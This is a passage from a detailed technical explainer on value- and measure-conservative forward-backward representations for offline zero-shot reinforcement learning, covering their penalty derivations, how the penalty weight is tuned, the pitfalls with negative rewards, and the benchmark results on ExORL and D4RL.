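| Unsupported | 12 | 0.87 | 0.87 | lowered |
| Unsupported | 8 | 0.02 | 0.02 | almost unchanged |

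The penalty falls mainly on the unsupported action that the policy would choose, and it weakens as that action's value drops. If that value fell from 12 to 9, the recorded action would rank highest, but the penalty would still be 0.41 and would keep pushing the unsupported action's value down slightly.

The three derivatives add up to zero, so adding 40 to every value would leave the penalty at 2.14, even if all three estimates were then far too high. VC-FB corrects an overestimate shared by all actions only indirectly, through better targets. In the three-state environment from the previous section, the penalty lowers the estimate for the overrated action a₂, and no recorded transition pushes it back up. Once the policy stops choosing a₂, the inflated estimate for a₀ falls from 78.4 to about 49 if α is small.

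The penalty lowers the unsupported action's estimate of 12 whether or not that estimate is correct. If the action really is worth 12, the agent takes the recorded action worth 10 instead. The penalty is based on the assumption that, on poor data, unsupported actions with high estimates are more often overestimated than truly better than the recorded ones.

### What the penalty does to the successor measure

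FB trains F to predict future states, so a penalty on values must also change those predictions. An idealised case shows how. Suppose that B is fixed, that the average of BBᵀ is exactly the identity matrix, and that F can take any value separately for each combination of s, a and z. Minimising the VC-FB loss then moves F away from its unpenalised solution by

−(α/2) ( μ(a|s, z)/π_β(a|s) − 1 ) z

where μ is the distribution proportional to exp(Fᵀz). For an action that μ favours more than the data does, this is a step directly against z. The inner product with B(s₊) gives the change in predicted time: it falls in states whose B points along z and rises in states whose B points the other way. In other words, the model now predicts that the action leads away from the states that the task rewards. The policy's preference for overestimated actions inflates the same predictions in the opposite direction,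 so the correction goes where the error is.

Lowering an action's value for z need not raise it for −z, the task with the opposite rewards, because F takes z as an input. If F depended only on s and a, lowering one value would raise the other. With z as an input, F can predict that the unsupported action leads to states that are bad for whichever task it is given. The predictions for z and −z cannot both be right about the next state, which does not depend on the task, but this does not harm the policy because it uses only one task vector at a time.

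No theorem extends CQL's guarantee to FB. In the idealised case, Fᵀz follows an ordinary backup for the reward B(s)ᵀz, so an argument similar to Kumar and colleagues' might apply to each task vector. Real training breaks the assumptions because B changes along with F, which changes the reward that each z represents, and one network has to fit every task at once. B may also be unable to fully represent the test reward. Jeen and colleagues state that their paper contains no theoretical proofs, so the case for VC-FB relies on the analogy with CQL and on experiments.

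### Sampling the continuous actions

For continuous actions the sum becomes an integral, which the algorithm estimates from samples. Following CQL, Jeen and colleagues draw three actions uniformly from the whole action space, three from the current policy in the state s, and three from the current policy in the next state s′. They report that more samples generally improve performance, but they chose three from each source to limit computation.

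These samples over-represent the policy's favourite actions. The paper's formula corrects for this by dividing each exp(Fᵀz) by the probability density with which its source produces that action, a standard technique called importance sampling. Walker's six-dimensional action space, with each torque between −1 and 1, has a volume of 64. A uniform sample therefore has a density of 1/64, and dividing by it is equivalent to adding log 64 = 4.16 to Fᵀz. The policy adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each torque. Ignoring truncation, an action at the centre of that noise has a density of about 63, so the division is equivalent to subtracting 4.14 from Fᵀz. A uniform sample therefore counts about 4,000 times as much as a central policy sample with the same Fᵀz.

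The code that Jeen and colleagues print in their appendix has no such weights. It takes a plain log-sum-exp over the sampled values, and it departs from the formula in three other ways:

- The recorded action is among the samples, repeated as often as there are actions from the policy.
- The code evaluates the next-state actions in s′, whereas the formula evaluates them in s.
- The penalty is the sum of the penalties for the two forward networks that FB trains.

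Leaving out the weights need not be a mistake. Apart from a constant, a plain log-sum-exp over samples from a distribution ρ estimates log E_ρ[exp(Q)]. The derivation gives this same quantity if the entropy bonus is replaced with a bonus for keeping μ close to ρ. Kumar and colleagues tested such a version, with the previous policy as ρ. It trained more stably than the entropy version on a simulated hand with 24 joints, where the importance weights vary a lot, and scored 55.8 against 37.5 on one of the hand tasks. But in a medium-sized maze with a four-legged robot, it scored 4.6 against 61.2. These results make it hard to guess whether the omission helps or hurts VC-FB, whose samples also include uniform and recorded actions.

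Evaluating actions in s′ is harder to justify from the derivation, because the log-sum-exp then mixes values from two different states. If the agent is approaching a goal, the values in s′ may be higher because s′ is closer to it. But the policy's actions in s′ are the ones that enter the bootstrapped targets, so lowering their values addresses the problem directly. Jeen and colleagues do not compare the two versions. If they ran the code as printed, their scores are evidence for the unweighted penalty with next-state values, and only indirectly for the formula.

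### The weight α and the conservative budget

Jeen and colleagues first tried fixed values of α and found that performance was fragile and that no value worked across environments. They then adopted CQL's automatic tuning. Write "gap" for the log-sum-exp minus the average recorded value. The training problem becomes

minimise over F and B, maximise over α ≥ 0: L_FB + α (gap − τ)

where τ is the conservative budget. Jeen and colleagues set it to 50 on ExORL and 45 on D4RL. If the gap exceeds the budget, a larger α increases the objective, so α grows and the penalty becomes stronger. If the gap is below the budget, α shrinks towards zero.

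In the example with values 10, 12 and 8, the gap of 2.14 is well below the budget. If that gap were typical of the whole batch, α would shrink toward zero, training would continue almost as in vanilla FB, and the policy would keep choosing the unsupported action. As configured, VC-FB therefore guards against large overestimates but leaves small ones in place, even when they change which action ranks highest.

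The paper describes α as close to zero below the budget and proportional to the excess above it. The code in Jeen's thesis changes α more gradually. It stores log α and takes one gradient step on it per update, upwards if the gap is above the budget and downwards if it is below. If those steps are about 0.0001, the learning rate of the other networks, α needs roughly 10,000 updates to shrink by a factor of 2.7. The strength of the penalty therefore depends on the recent history of the gap, and α can never reach exactly zero.

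A budget of 50 is much smaller relative to Fᵀz than to the true value of a control task, which is at most 50 at γ = 0.98. The two are in different units, because the reward that z stands for during training is approximately B(s)ᵀz. Both vectors have length √d, so for d = 50 this reward can equal the whole budget in a single state, if B matches z exactly there. If the average of BBᵀ over the dataset is the identity, the reward's root mean square is √50, or about 7.1. Collecting 7.1 at every step forever would be worth about 354, and the budget is a seventh of that. The printed code adds the gaps of the two forward networks, so the tolerance is about 25 for each.

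Because z has a fixed length, all tasks have the same overall reward scale. If a user later multiplies a reward by ten, the budget is unaffected, because it was applied before the user specified the reward. But the spread of action values still differs between tasks. A poor action may lose a fraction of a second of progress in one task and send the agent into the wrong room in another. A gap of 50 is serious in the first task and perhaps ordinary in the second. The typical scale also differs between environments. It is 354 in Walker and 1,000 in Maze, where d = 100 and γ = 0.99. The budget is 50 in both, which is about 14% of the typical scale in Walker and 5% in Maze.

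There is also only one α, and it responds to the average gap over all the sampled states and tasks. Suppose a tenth of the tasks have a gap of 400 and the rest have none. The average is 40, which is within the budget, so the penalty weakens even though some tasks have severe overestimates. If the gap in those tasks were 1,000, the average would be 100, and α would grow for every task, including those that needed no correction. A separate budget for each task vector would avoid this, but there are infinitely many task vectors, so another network would have to predict the budgets or the weights. The choice of budget matters in practice, particularly on narrow data.

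### The training loop and its cost

Each of the million training steps of VC-FB goes as follows:

1. Draw 512 transitions (s, a, s′) from the dataset and a task vector z for each.
2. Compute the FB loss as in vanilla FB.
3. Sample the additional actions, compute their values Fᵀz, and take the log-sum-exp minus the value of the recorded action.
4. Move α up or down according to whether this gap exceeds the budget.
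5. Add α times the gap to the FB loss and update F and B by one gradient step.
6. Update the actor, again as in vanilla FB.
7. Move the target networks 1% of the way towards the current F and B.

Steps 3 and 4 are new, and step 5 has an additional term. The actor's update does not pull the policy towards the data, so the penalty works only if it changes the slope of Fᵀz that the actor follows. In the maze without leftward tilts, for example, the values must fall as the tilt goes below zero. In the printed code, α can reach a million, but the code also limits every component of the gradient to between −1 and 1, which prevents a sudden large penalty from badly damaging the networks in one step.

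Training takes about 12 hours per environment on one A100 GPU, compared with 4 hours for vanilla FB. *Conservative World Models* (2023), the first version of the paper by Jeen and colleagues, attributes most of the difference to log-sum-exp and concatenation operations on large arrays, and says a more efficient implementation is very likely possible. This explanation is a little surprising for VC-FB, because the log-sum-exp runs over only 6,144 numbers per forward network (twelve sampled values for each of 512 transitions). The additional evaluations of F and the actor probably account for a good part of the time. The explanation fits measure-conservative FB (MC-FB) better, since MC-FB compares each sampled action with many future states.

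VC-FB takes less training time than single-task methods when a domain has several tasks. CQL takes about 4 hours per task, so training it separately on Walker's four tasks takes 16 hours, and on Quadruped's five tasks 20. VC-FB takes 12 hours to cover all the tasks in either domain, including any specified later. At test time it takes no longer than vanilla FB, because the penalty is used only during training.

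### Value-conservative successor features

The penalty can also be applied to successor features, since it does not depend on anything particular to FB. Successor features also learn from targets that contain the policy's next action, so Jeen and colleagues expect them to overestimate unsupported actions in the same way. Their value-conservative version, VC-SF, replaces F(s, a, z)ᵀz with ψ(s, a, z)ᵀz in the penalty and keeps the sampling and the tuning of α. VC-SF is closer to CQL than VC-FB is in one respect, because its loss for ψ is ordinary Q-learning with the reward φ(s′)ᵀz, which does not change during training if φ is fixed. Jeen and colleagues derive VC-SF but report no scores for it, and their public code repository does not list it among its algorithms.

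## How does the measure-conservative penalty work, and what does it assume about rewards?

Measure-conservative FB (MC-FB) penalises FB's predictions of how much time the agent will spend in future states, instead of the values computed from those predictions. A value is predicted time multiplied by reward, summed over states, so if no reward is negative, predicting less time after an unsupported action also lowers that action's value. Jeen and colleagues tested both penalties because they could not tell in advance which would work better.

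### The loss

MC-FB puts F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s₊) where VC-FB has F(s, a, z)ᵀz:

L_MC-FB = L_FB + α ( E_{s, z, s₊}[ log Σ_a exp( F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s₊) ) ] − E_{(s, a), z, s₊}[ F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s₊) ] )

Here s₊ is a future state drawn independently from the dataset. The sampled actions, the log-sum-exp and the conservative budget are the same as in VC-FB. Jeen and colleagues explain informally that if we do not know where an unsupported action leads, we should assume it is unlikely to lead to any future state, whatever the task. They compare this with single-task offline methods that penalise the predictions of a learned model of the environment.

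Up to a scale factor, F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s₊) is the value of action a for the task of reaching s₊ if the agent follows π_z afterwards. MC-FB therefore penalises the values of many goal-reaching tasks, one for each state in the data, whereas VC-FB penalises the value for z, the task π_z is trained for. In MC-FB's penalty, z only determines which policy the agent follows after the first action.

### Every action has to lead somewhere

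The informal idea that an action can be unlikely to lead to every state conflicts with the definition of the successor measure, which gives every action the same total time across states. *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (2024) rescales this total to 1, which makes the measure a probability distribution over states. If an action is less likely to lead to some states, it must therefore be more likely to lead to others.

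FᵀB is a density relative to the data, so averaging it over dataset states gives the total. Touati and Ollivier point out that M has no exact density in continuous spaces, because it includes a point mass at the starting state. FᵀB can then match M only in averages, but the total is such an average. The main equation of Jeen and colleagues draws the actions to penalise from a distribution μ(a|s) that depends only on the current state, and it averages the penalty over s₊. Taken literally, that penalty compares equal quantities in an exact model, 50 for the unsupported actions and 50 for the recorded ones.

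The comparison could still be useful in a trained model, whose totals may be wrong. In the three-state environment, the model predicts 80 units of time in s₁ for the unsupported action a₂. The correct total is 50, so this error would show up in the average. A wrong split with the right total would not, such as the earlier example of 30 units in s₁ and 20 in s₂ when all 50 belong in s₂. The penalty would also keep pushing the totals of unsupported actions down after they reach the correct 50.

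The literal penalty could also raise an unsupported action's value. In the idealised case used for VC-FB, if B can also represent a constant reward, the penalty lowers FᵀB for an unsupported action by the same amount at every future state. The action's value for a task then falls in proportion to the task's average reward over the dataset. If that average is zero, the value doesn't change, and if it is negative, the value rises. This is reasoned from the definitions, and no published experiment tests the literal version.

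### The code uses a separate log-sum-exp for each pair of states

The code in an appendix to Jeen's thesis avoids part of this problem. It computes FᵀB for every combination of sampled action, current state and future state, taking the future states from the same batch. With 12 sampled actions and a batch of 512, that makes about 3.1 million inner products per forward network, compared with 6,144 in VC-FB. The code then takes the log-sum-exp over actions for each pair of current and future states, and averages the results over the pairs.

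The order matters because the action with the largest FᵀB can now differ between future states. In the three-state environment, let a₁ be the recorded action in s₀ and a₂ the only unsupported action. Each state makes up a third of the data, so the exact FᵀB is three times the true successor time.

| Future state | FᵀB for a₁ (recorded) | FᵀB for a₂ (unsupported) | Log-sum-exp | Gap to the recorded action |
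|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| s₁ | 150 | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| s₂ | 0 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 100.23 | 50.23 |

Averaging first would give a gap of only 0.69, the logarithm of 2, which is the gap whenever the two numbers are equal. Taking the log-sum-exp for each pair gives 50.23, almost all of it from s₂, which a₂ reaches and a₁ does not. The penalty therefore lowers the predicted time in s₂ after a₂, even though that prediction is correct. In general, the penalty lowers an unsupported action's predicted time mainly in the states where its predicted time is higher than that of the other actions.

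If a₂ has a predicted 80 units in s₁, the penalty lowers that prediction, because FᵀB is then 240 for a₂ and 150 for a₁. If the prediction is instead wrongly split into 30 units in s₁ and 20 in s₂, the penalty lowers the wrong part. The false 30 units in s₁ hardly change, because a₁ reaches s₁ even better, while the 20 units in s₂, already too few, shrink further.

The pairwise version does have one attractive property. Any non-negative reward is a weighted sum of goal-reaching rewards with no negative weights. The log-sum-exp is convex, so the log-sum-exp of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the log-sum-exps. If the recorded action is among those compared, as it is in the code, no gap is negative, and it follows that

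gap for the reward r ≤ (largest value of r) × (average gap over future states)

if the same policy π_z follows the first action on both sides. For example, a reward of 3 in s₂ and 0 elsewhere gives a gap of 150, and the bound is 3 × 50.23 = 150.69. Keeping the average gap small therefore limits how far any unsupported action can outrank the recorded one, for every non-negative reward at once. The bound can be loose, and it fails once the reward has negative weights.

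Even an exact model can exceed the budget. The exact model in the table has a gap of about 100 when summed over the two forward networks, twice the ExORL budget. The weight α would grow, and the penalty would distort correct predictions. The example is extreme because one action determines the whole future. A single torque command rarely determines where a walking robot spends the rest of an episode, so an exact model of such a robot would probably have much smaller gaps.

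### Missing time counts as a reward of zero

Neither version of the penalty specifies where the removed time should go. If the predicted total for an action falls from 50 to 46, the four missing units of time add nothing to the action's value, as if the agent spent them in an imaginary state with a reward of zero. This is pessimistic if zero is the worst possible reward, but if some rewards are negative, the imaginary state is better than some of the real ones.

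Jeen and colleagues explicitly define rewards as non-negative and use that assumption to justify the measure penalty. FB doesn't need this restriction, because its optimality result for an exact factorisation covers bounded rewards of either sign.

Suppose a hazard has a reward of −1 and every other state has a reward of 0. An unsupported action leads to 5 units of time at the hazard, while the recorded action leads to 2. The true values are −5 and −2, so the agent should take the recorded action. Now suppose the penalty cuts the unsupported action's predicted time at the hazard from 5 to 1.

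| | Time at the hazard | Time elsewhere | Value | Value after adding 1 to every reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded action | 2 | 48 | −2 | 48 |
| Unsupported action, true measure | 5 | 45 | −5 | 45 |
| Unsupported action, after the penalty | 1 | 45 | −1 | 45 |

The penalty has raised the unsupported action's value from −5 to −1, and the agent now prefers it. The model had predicted the danger correctly, and a penalty meant to make it cautious introduced the error. In the pairwise version, the penalty weakens once the unsupported action's predicted time at the hazard falls below the recorded action's, so the predicted time might stop falling just under 2, and the agent would still make the wrong choice.

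The last column of the table shows a second problem, which is that adding a constant to every reward can change the agent's choice. Normally, if episodes cannot end early, such a constant doesn't change which action is best, because every action has the same total time and gains the same amount. After the penalty, the totals are 50 for the recorded action and 46 for the unsupported one, so adding c to every reward raises their values by 50c and 46c. The agent takes the unsupported action with the original rewards but the recorded one once c exceeds 0.25, even though the task is the same.

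The inner product FᵀB can also fall below zero. If the predicted time at the hazard fell to −2, the unsupported action would appear to be worth 2, although no action can be worth more than 0 in this task. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* examined MC-FB on two Walker tasks with RND data, computing FᵀB from the starts of episodes to randomly drawn states. MC-FB's predictions were more plausible than those of vanilla FB, but many were still negative and some were enormous. Vanilla FB has the same defect, so the penalty may not be the cause, but the penalty does not reliably remove the defect.

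### Taking the smaller of two measures

The same sign problem arises when FB uses the smaller of its two forward networks' predicted measures in the bootstrapped target, a technique it had already borrowed from TD3. Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2024) point out in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* that a minimum over measures may act as a minimum for a reward r but as a maximum for −r.

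Suppose the reward at the hazard is −1 and the two networks predict 5 and 1 units of measure there, which give values of −5 and −1. Taking the minimum of the measures before multiplying by the reward selects the optimistic value, −1, while taking the minimum afterwards selects the pessimistic value, −5. Taking the minimum of the measures can also lower their total. If one network predicts 30 and 20 units in two states and the other predicts 20 and 30, the minimum is 20 in each state, so the total falls from 50 to 40.

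Cetin and colleagues therefore average the two measures in the target. In the actor's loss, where F has already been multiplied by z, they still use a minimum. They also gave the two forward networks fully separate parameters. Together, the minimum and the separate networks raised vanilla FB's average score on Cheetah's walking task from 276 to 500, and on running from 77 to 106. The spread between seeds on walking was about 300 points, so this is weak evidence, and it doesn't show how much each change contributed. When they trained the policy by advantage weighting, the changes made almost no difference on walking.

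### Why the sign does not matter in the same way for VC-FB

VC-FB penalises Fᵀz, which already includes the reward's sign. Suppose the model predicts 1 unit of time at the hazard after the unsupported action, when the true figure is 5. The estimated value of −1 is higher than the recorded action's −2, so VC-FB lowers it, which it can do by raising the predicted time at the hazard. MC-FB puts little pressure on this prediction because 1 unit is already below the recorded action's 2, and any change it did make would lower the prediction further, whereas VC-FB can raise it.

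Adding a constant to the reward is also less of a problem for VC-FB. In an exact model, the constant adds the same amount to every action's value, and the penalty depends only on the differences between those values. The constant does change the task vector, and rescaling the vector to its usual length slightly shrinks those differences. VC-FB does not keep the totals at 50 either, and it can still be wrong about which action is better. But it directly penalises the value that the policy maximises for each task, so the penalty cannot raise an unsupported action's value by reducing its predicted bad consequences.

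### How far shifting the rewards helps

A user can add a constant to make every reward non-negative. In the hazard example, adding 1 restores the right choice. This is easy to do in FB because only the task vector has to change.

The size of the shift then affects the agent's behaviour. Another unsupported action might avoid the hazard completely, giving it a true value of 0, better than the recorded action's −2. If the penalty cuts its total time to 46, then after adding 1 to the rewards it appears to be worth 46, while the recorded action appears to be worth 48, so the agent chooses the recorded action even though it is worse. Each further unit of shift lowers the unsupported action's value relative to the recorded one by another 4, regardless of the task. With a shift of 0.25, the agent would correctly choose the unsupported action, which would appear to be worth 11.5 against the recorded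 action's 10.5, but the hazard's reward would still be negative.

The user also has to know the lowest possible reward. If the task is specified by a sample of up to 10,000 reward-labelled states, the sample may miss a rare state with a very low reward. Overestimating the shift to be safe causes a different problem, because adding c to the reward adds c times the average of B to the task vector. A large c therefore makes the vectors of different tasks point in nearly the same direction, and the actor has to distinguish them by small differences.

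The benchmarks mostly satisfy the assumption. The ExORL tasks have rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, so the hazard example does not apply to their test rewards. Jeen and colleagues describe one exception among their D4RL tasks, HalfCheetah, which gives a negative reward for moving backwards. The violation is probably mild there, since the data come mostly from agents running forwards. These benchmarks provide little evidence about tasks where rewards are mostly negative, such as those that penalize energy use or damage. In such tasks, predicting less time in the states with negative rewards makes every action look better.

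The assumption does not hold during training, even if test rewards are non-negative. Half of the task vectors come from a uniform distribution over a sphere, so z and −z are equally likely, and they represent rewards of opposite sign. For many of these vectors, the penalty raises the estimated value of some harmful unsupported actions. If the policy chooses such an action, its prediction enters the bootstrapped targets. For example, if the action has a predicted total of 46, a recorded action leading to it gets a target of 1 + 0.98 × 46 = 46.08 instead of 50, so the shortfall spreads to recorded actions. Test tasks with non-negative rewards use other task vectors but the same networks F and B, so shifting the test reward cannot undo any effect on the shared parameters.

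## How much did the two penalties improve performance on poor data?

Neither penalty comes with a guarantee, so the evidence for both comes largely from experiments that Jeen and colleagues published in 2024. On small samples of exploratory data, VC-FB scored about 49% higher than vanilla FB, and MC-FB about 37% higher. On narrow data from D4RL, vanilla FB failed almost completely. Both penalties restored much of its performance, but CQL still did better.

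### The ExORL experiment

Jeen and colleagues used 17 tasks across four domains (Walker, Quadruped, Maze and Jaco). For each domain, they sampled 100,000 transitions uniformly from the RND, DIAYN and RANDOM datasets, giving 51 combinations of dataset and task. The core experiments used five seeds per method and took about 110 GPU-days.

Jeen and colleagues compared the FB variants with four other methods: SF-LAP, GC-IQL, CQL and offline TD3. SF-LAP is the version of successor features that uses Laplacian eigenfunctions. GC-IQL learns to reach a given goal state. Walker and Quadruped have no natural goal state, so GC-IQL was given the labelled state with the highest reward, which is a poor substitute for a task like "keep running". CQL and offline TD3 should have had a large advantage, because they were trained separately on each task with its rewards.

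| Method | Trained with the task's rewards? | IQM | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SF-LAP | no | 92 | 87 | 108 |
| GC-IQL | no | 95 | 126 | 104 |
| Vanilla FB | no | 99 | 118 | 104 |
| CQL | yes | 128 | 138 | 132 |
| MC-FB | no | 136 | 142 | 133 |
| VC-FB | no | 148 | 154 | 144 |

The text of the paper puts MC-FB at 150% of vanilla FB's IQM and VC-FB at 137%, but the table reverses their order, with VC-FB at 149% and MC-FB at 137%. The same passage puts MC-FB at 111% of CQL and VC-FB at 120%, but the table gives 106% and 116%. Jeen repeats all four percentages from the text in the thesis. The introduction of *Conservative World Models* mistakenly says the methods outperform vanilla FB "by up to 150%", which would mean two and a half times its score.

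The size of the improvement depends on the statistic. VC-FB's gain over vanilla FB is 49% by the IQM, 38% by the median and 31% by the mean. The three FB methods rank in the same order on all three statistics. Jeen and colleagues also plot the proportion of runs that exceed each possible score, and this proportion is always at least as high for both penalised methods as for vanilla FB. The plot compares overall distributions, so a penalty could still lower the score on particular tasks.

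All these scores are low on a scale that runs to 1,000. VC-FB reduced the average shortfall from the maximum only from 89% to 84%. An agent with an average score of 154 is still far from solving most of the tasks, although Jeen and colleagues point out that a score of 1,000 is out of reach on many of them.

### Most of the gain came from RND data

The next table averages the published task scores within each domain to show which domains the gains came from. These are ordinary means, so they do not match the paper's IQMs.

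| Data and domain | Vanilla FB | MC-FB | VC-FB | CQL | Offline TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND, Walker | 252 | 249 | 394 | 187 | 205 |
| RND, Quadruped | 97 | 97 | 156 | 128 | 73 |
| RND, Maze | 96 | 302 | 285 | 312 | 366 |
| RND, Jaco | 2 | 13 | 3 | 29 | 0 |
| DIAYN, Walker | 260 | 237 | 257 | 185 | 155 |
| DIAYN, Quadruped | 323 | 324 | 299 | 186 | 487 |
| DIAYN, Maze | 144 | 220 | 228 | 426 | 635 |
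| DIAYN, Jaco | 5 | 7 | 6 | 12 | 0 |

VC-FB scored 1,858 points more than vanilla FB in total across all 51 combinations, and 1,624 of those points came from the RND data. Nearly every method did badly on the RANDOM data. Jeen and colleagues report that VC-FB's IQM score on RND was 2.5 times vanilla FB's, and MC-FB's was 1.8 times vanilla FB's.

Walker on RND data is the clearest case. The brackets in this table hold 95% confidence intervals.

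| Walker task, RND data | Vanilla FB | MC-FB | VC-FB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 184 (123–278) | 247 (164–299) | 446 (435–460) |
| Stand | 558 (498–637) | 480 (402–517) | 624 (604–639) |
| Run | 101 (90–135) | 106 (72–137) | 179 (165–197) |
| Flip | 163 (90–212) | 164 (131–192) | 325 (292–350) |

VC-FB more than doubled vanilla FB's walking score, and its intervals for walking, running and flipping lie entirely above those of vanilla FB. Its walking scores also vary much less across seeds. But its walking score of 446 is little more than half of the 821 that vanilla FB reached on the full RND dataset, so the penalty only partly made up for the missing data.

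*Conservative World Models* suggests why a penalty should help on Walker. The robot starts with bent knees, and all four tasks require it to stand up first. If the data contains few actions that make the robot fall, vanilla FB may overrate falling in every task, and a penalty that corrects this will help in every task. The paper makes this argument about data from a controller that never falls, but 100,000 transitions of exploratory data could have similar gaps. However, the argument applies equally to MC-FB, which hardly improved on vanilla FB in Walker.

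Almost all of MC-FB's gain on RND came from Maze. The point mass always starts in the top left of four rooms, and vanilla FB scored only on the task whose goal is in that room. VC-FB also scored 479 in the bottom-left room, while MC-FB scored 384 there and 99 in the top-right room. These results vary widely between seeds, and the interval for VC-FB's 479 runs from 56 to 725. Such variation is expected in a sparse task, where a run either finds the goal or scores almost nothing. No method scored in the bottom-right room with this data.

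The DIAYN results are much less favourable to the penalties. VC-FB's total over the 17 tasks was 6% higher than vanilla FB's, but all of that gain came from one task, reaching the goal in the starting room of the maze, where the score rose from 576 to 910. VC-FB scored slightly below vanilla FB on all five Quadruped tasks. The two methods' confidence intervals overlap on every DIAYN task, which with five seeds does not rule out a real difference but gives little reason to believe in one.

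The penalties helped most on RND, even though Jeen and colleagues rank it as the best of the three datasets, possibly because vanilla FB had more to gain there. Vanilla FB averaged 111 on the RND tasks and 191 on the DIAYN tasks, with the largest difference on Quadruped. RND seeks out unfamiliar states, so a sample of 100,000 transitions contains few similar states to support any one action, but VC-FB can still learn enough from it to do well. DIAYN's set of skills may give a more concentrated dataset, from which vanilla FB already learns most of what VC-FB can. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

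### Narrow data from D4RL

The ExORL datasets are small but exploratory. To test narrow data, Jeen and colleagues trained the same methods on six D4RL datasets, using three seeds. An expert scores about 100 on these datasets. The test task is to move forward, which the agents that collected the data were also doing, so the experiment tests whether FB can recover a skill shown in the data without being told the task in advance, not whether it can generalise to other tasks.

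| Dataset | Vanilla FB | MC-FB | VC-FB | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 3 | 32 | 39 | 36 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 7 | 20 | 31 | 42 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 3 | 24 | 27 | 43 |
| Walker2D medium | 7 | 36 | 42 | 70 |
| Walker2D medium-replay | 12 | 22 | 20 | 13 |
| Walker2D medium-expert | 3 | 74 | 82 | 102 |
| IQM | 5 | 28 | 34 | 48 |

Vanilla FB performed poorly even on data that includes expert demonstrations. On Walker2D medium-expert, it scored 3, while VC-FB scored 82. The IQM excludes this gain, the largest in the table, because with six datasets it drops each method's highest and lowest scores. The ordinary means are 6 for vanilla FB, 35 for MC-FB, 40 for VC-FB and 51 for CQL.

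These improvements are larger and more consistent than those on ExORL. Both penalties raised the score on every dataset and more than doubled it on all but Walker2D medium-replay, where vanilla FB already scored 12. This fits the unsupported-action explanation well, since agents pursuing one task leave most of the action space untried. SF-LAP, a different zero-shot method with no penalty, also avoided some of vanilla FB's collapse, with an IQM of 15.

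CQL scored higher than VC-FB on four of the six datasets. Jeen and colleagues believe narrow data requires choosing the penalty's weight more carefully. They think methods like IQL, which avoid this tuning by learning only from recorded actions, might do better.

### Why did VC-FB do better than MC-FB?

Jeen and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks that each penalty covers. VC-FB penalises values for task vectors z drawn from the training distribution, whereas MC-FB replaces the final z with B(s₊), where s₊ is a state in the dataset. A small dataset has fewer distinct states, so the vectors B(s₊) may point in only a few directions, and MC-FB's penalty may not correct the values of other tasks. On the full datasets, where B(s₊) should cover more directions, the two variants scored almost the same.

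The earlier paper, *Conservative World Models*, is more favourable to MC-FB. It introduces the method as a way to direct the penalty towards tasks that users are likely to set, rather than towards arbitrary directions of z that may correspond to no useful task. It already notes the drawback that the vectors B(s₊) may fill a far smaller part of the space.

To test the explanation, Jeen and colleagues built a third variant, directed VC-FB (DVC-FB), which penalises

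F(s, a, B(s₊))ᵀB(s₊)

DVC-FB uses VC-FB's penalty but takes every task vector from the data. If coverage is what matters, DVC-FB should do worse than both MC-FB and VC-FB on small datasets. Its IQM was indeed lower, at 108 compared with 136 for MC-FB and 148 for VC-FB, and it beat vanilla FB by only 9 points.

DVC-FB and VC-FB both penalise values and differ only in how they choose the task vectors, so comparing them shows fairly clearly how much that choice matters. According to the sampling procedure in an appendix, half of VC-FB's task vectors are already B(s) for states in the dataset, although the same appendix describes them as in practice uniform over the sphere. DVC-FB uses B(s) for all of its task vectors, so the two methods differ in only half of them. Replacing VC-FB's uniform half with B(s) vectors removed 40 of the 49 points that VC-FB had gained.

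The MC-FB results are harder to interpret because MC-FB differs from VC-FB both in its choice of vectors and in what it penalises, since it evaluates π_z on goals that π_z is not trying to reach. The conservative budget was 50 for both, although their typical gaps may differ. DVC-FB changes only the choice of vectors in VC-FB, so its low score shows that poor coverage could explain MC-FB's deficit, but not that it does. Jeen and colleagues ran DVC-FB only on the 100,000-transition datasets. Their hypothesis concerns what happens as the dataset shrinks, so testing it would require DVC-FB scores at several dataset sizes, or a measurement of how much of the sphere B(s₊) covers.

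The scores for individual domains do not follow the predicted order either. With RND data, DVC-FB beat MC-FB on all nine locomotion tasks, averaging 342 to MC-FB's 249 on Walker and 161 to 97 on Quadruped. MC-FB's higher aggregate score is due in large part to Maze, where it averaged 302 with RND data and DVC-FB averaged 124.

Maze's tasks are to reach particular places, which is the kind of task the vectors B(s₊) represent, so one would expect DVC-FB to do well there. VC-FB still averaged 285 on Maze, even though it applies half of its penalty to other directions. Jaco also consists of reaching tasks, and DVC-FB had the highest average of the FB methods there, but that average was only 12. Jeen and colleagues suspect that B(s₊) happens to cover Jaco's tasks well, since MC-FB also beats VC-FB there.

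The uniformly drawn vectors may also help for a reason other than covering the test tasks. All tasks share one network F, so penalising it for many task vectors may limit its predictions at unsupported actions across all tasks. A side experiment by Jeen and colleagues gives this a little support, though it concerned the actor's loss and not the penalty. They tried to fine-tune trained FB agents for a single task, and when they fixed z to that task in the actor's updates, performance quickly collapsed and never recovered. They took this to mean that uniform task vectors act as regularisation.

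The DVC-FB scores may also come from fewer runs than the others. Nearly all of their confidence intervals are exactly symmetric about the score, such as 250 (0–501) for the bottom-left room of the maze. Resampling two runs would give intervals like that, although the table's caption lists five seeds.

### Did VC-FB beat methods trained on the task itself?

Jeen and colleagues call it surprising that VC-FB and MC-FB outperformed CQL. To their knowledge, no offline agent trained for many tasks had beaten its single-task counterpart before. The result holds for the CQL agent they trained, but a better-tuned one might have scored higher.

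They ran CQL with the settings distributed with ExORL, which fix the penalty weight α at 0.01, although they had found fixed weights too fragile for their own methods. The documentation of CORL, a library of offline reinforcement learning algorithms, describes CQL as very sensitive to its many hyperparameters. A weight of 0.01 is also small. If μ chooses an action ten times as often as it occurs in the data, the penalty in one tabular update lowers the action's value by only 0.01 × 9 = 0.09, while true values can be as high as 50. The penalty can still build up on actions that never occur in the data, but a neural network also has to fit the recorded actions nearby, and a weak penalty may not be enough to change its predictions.

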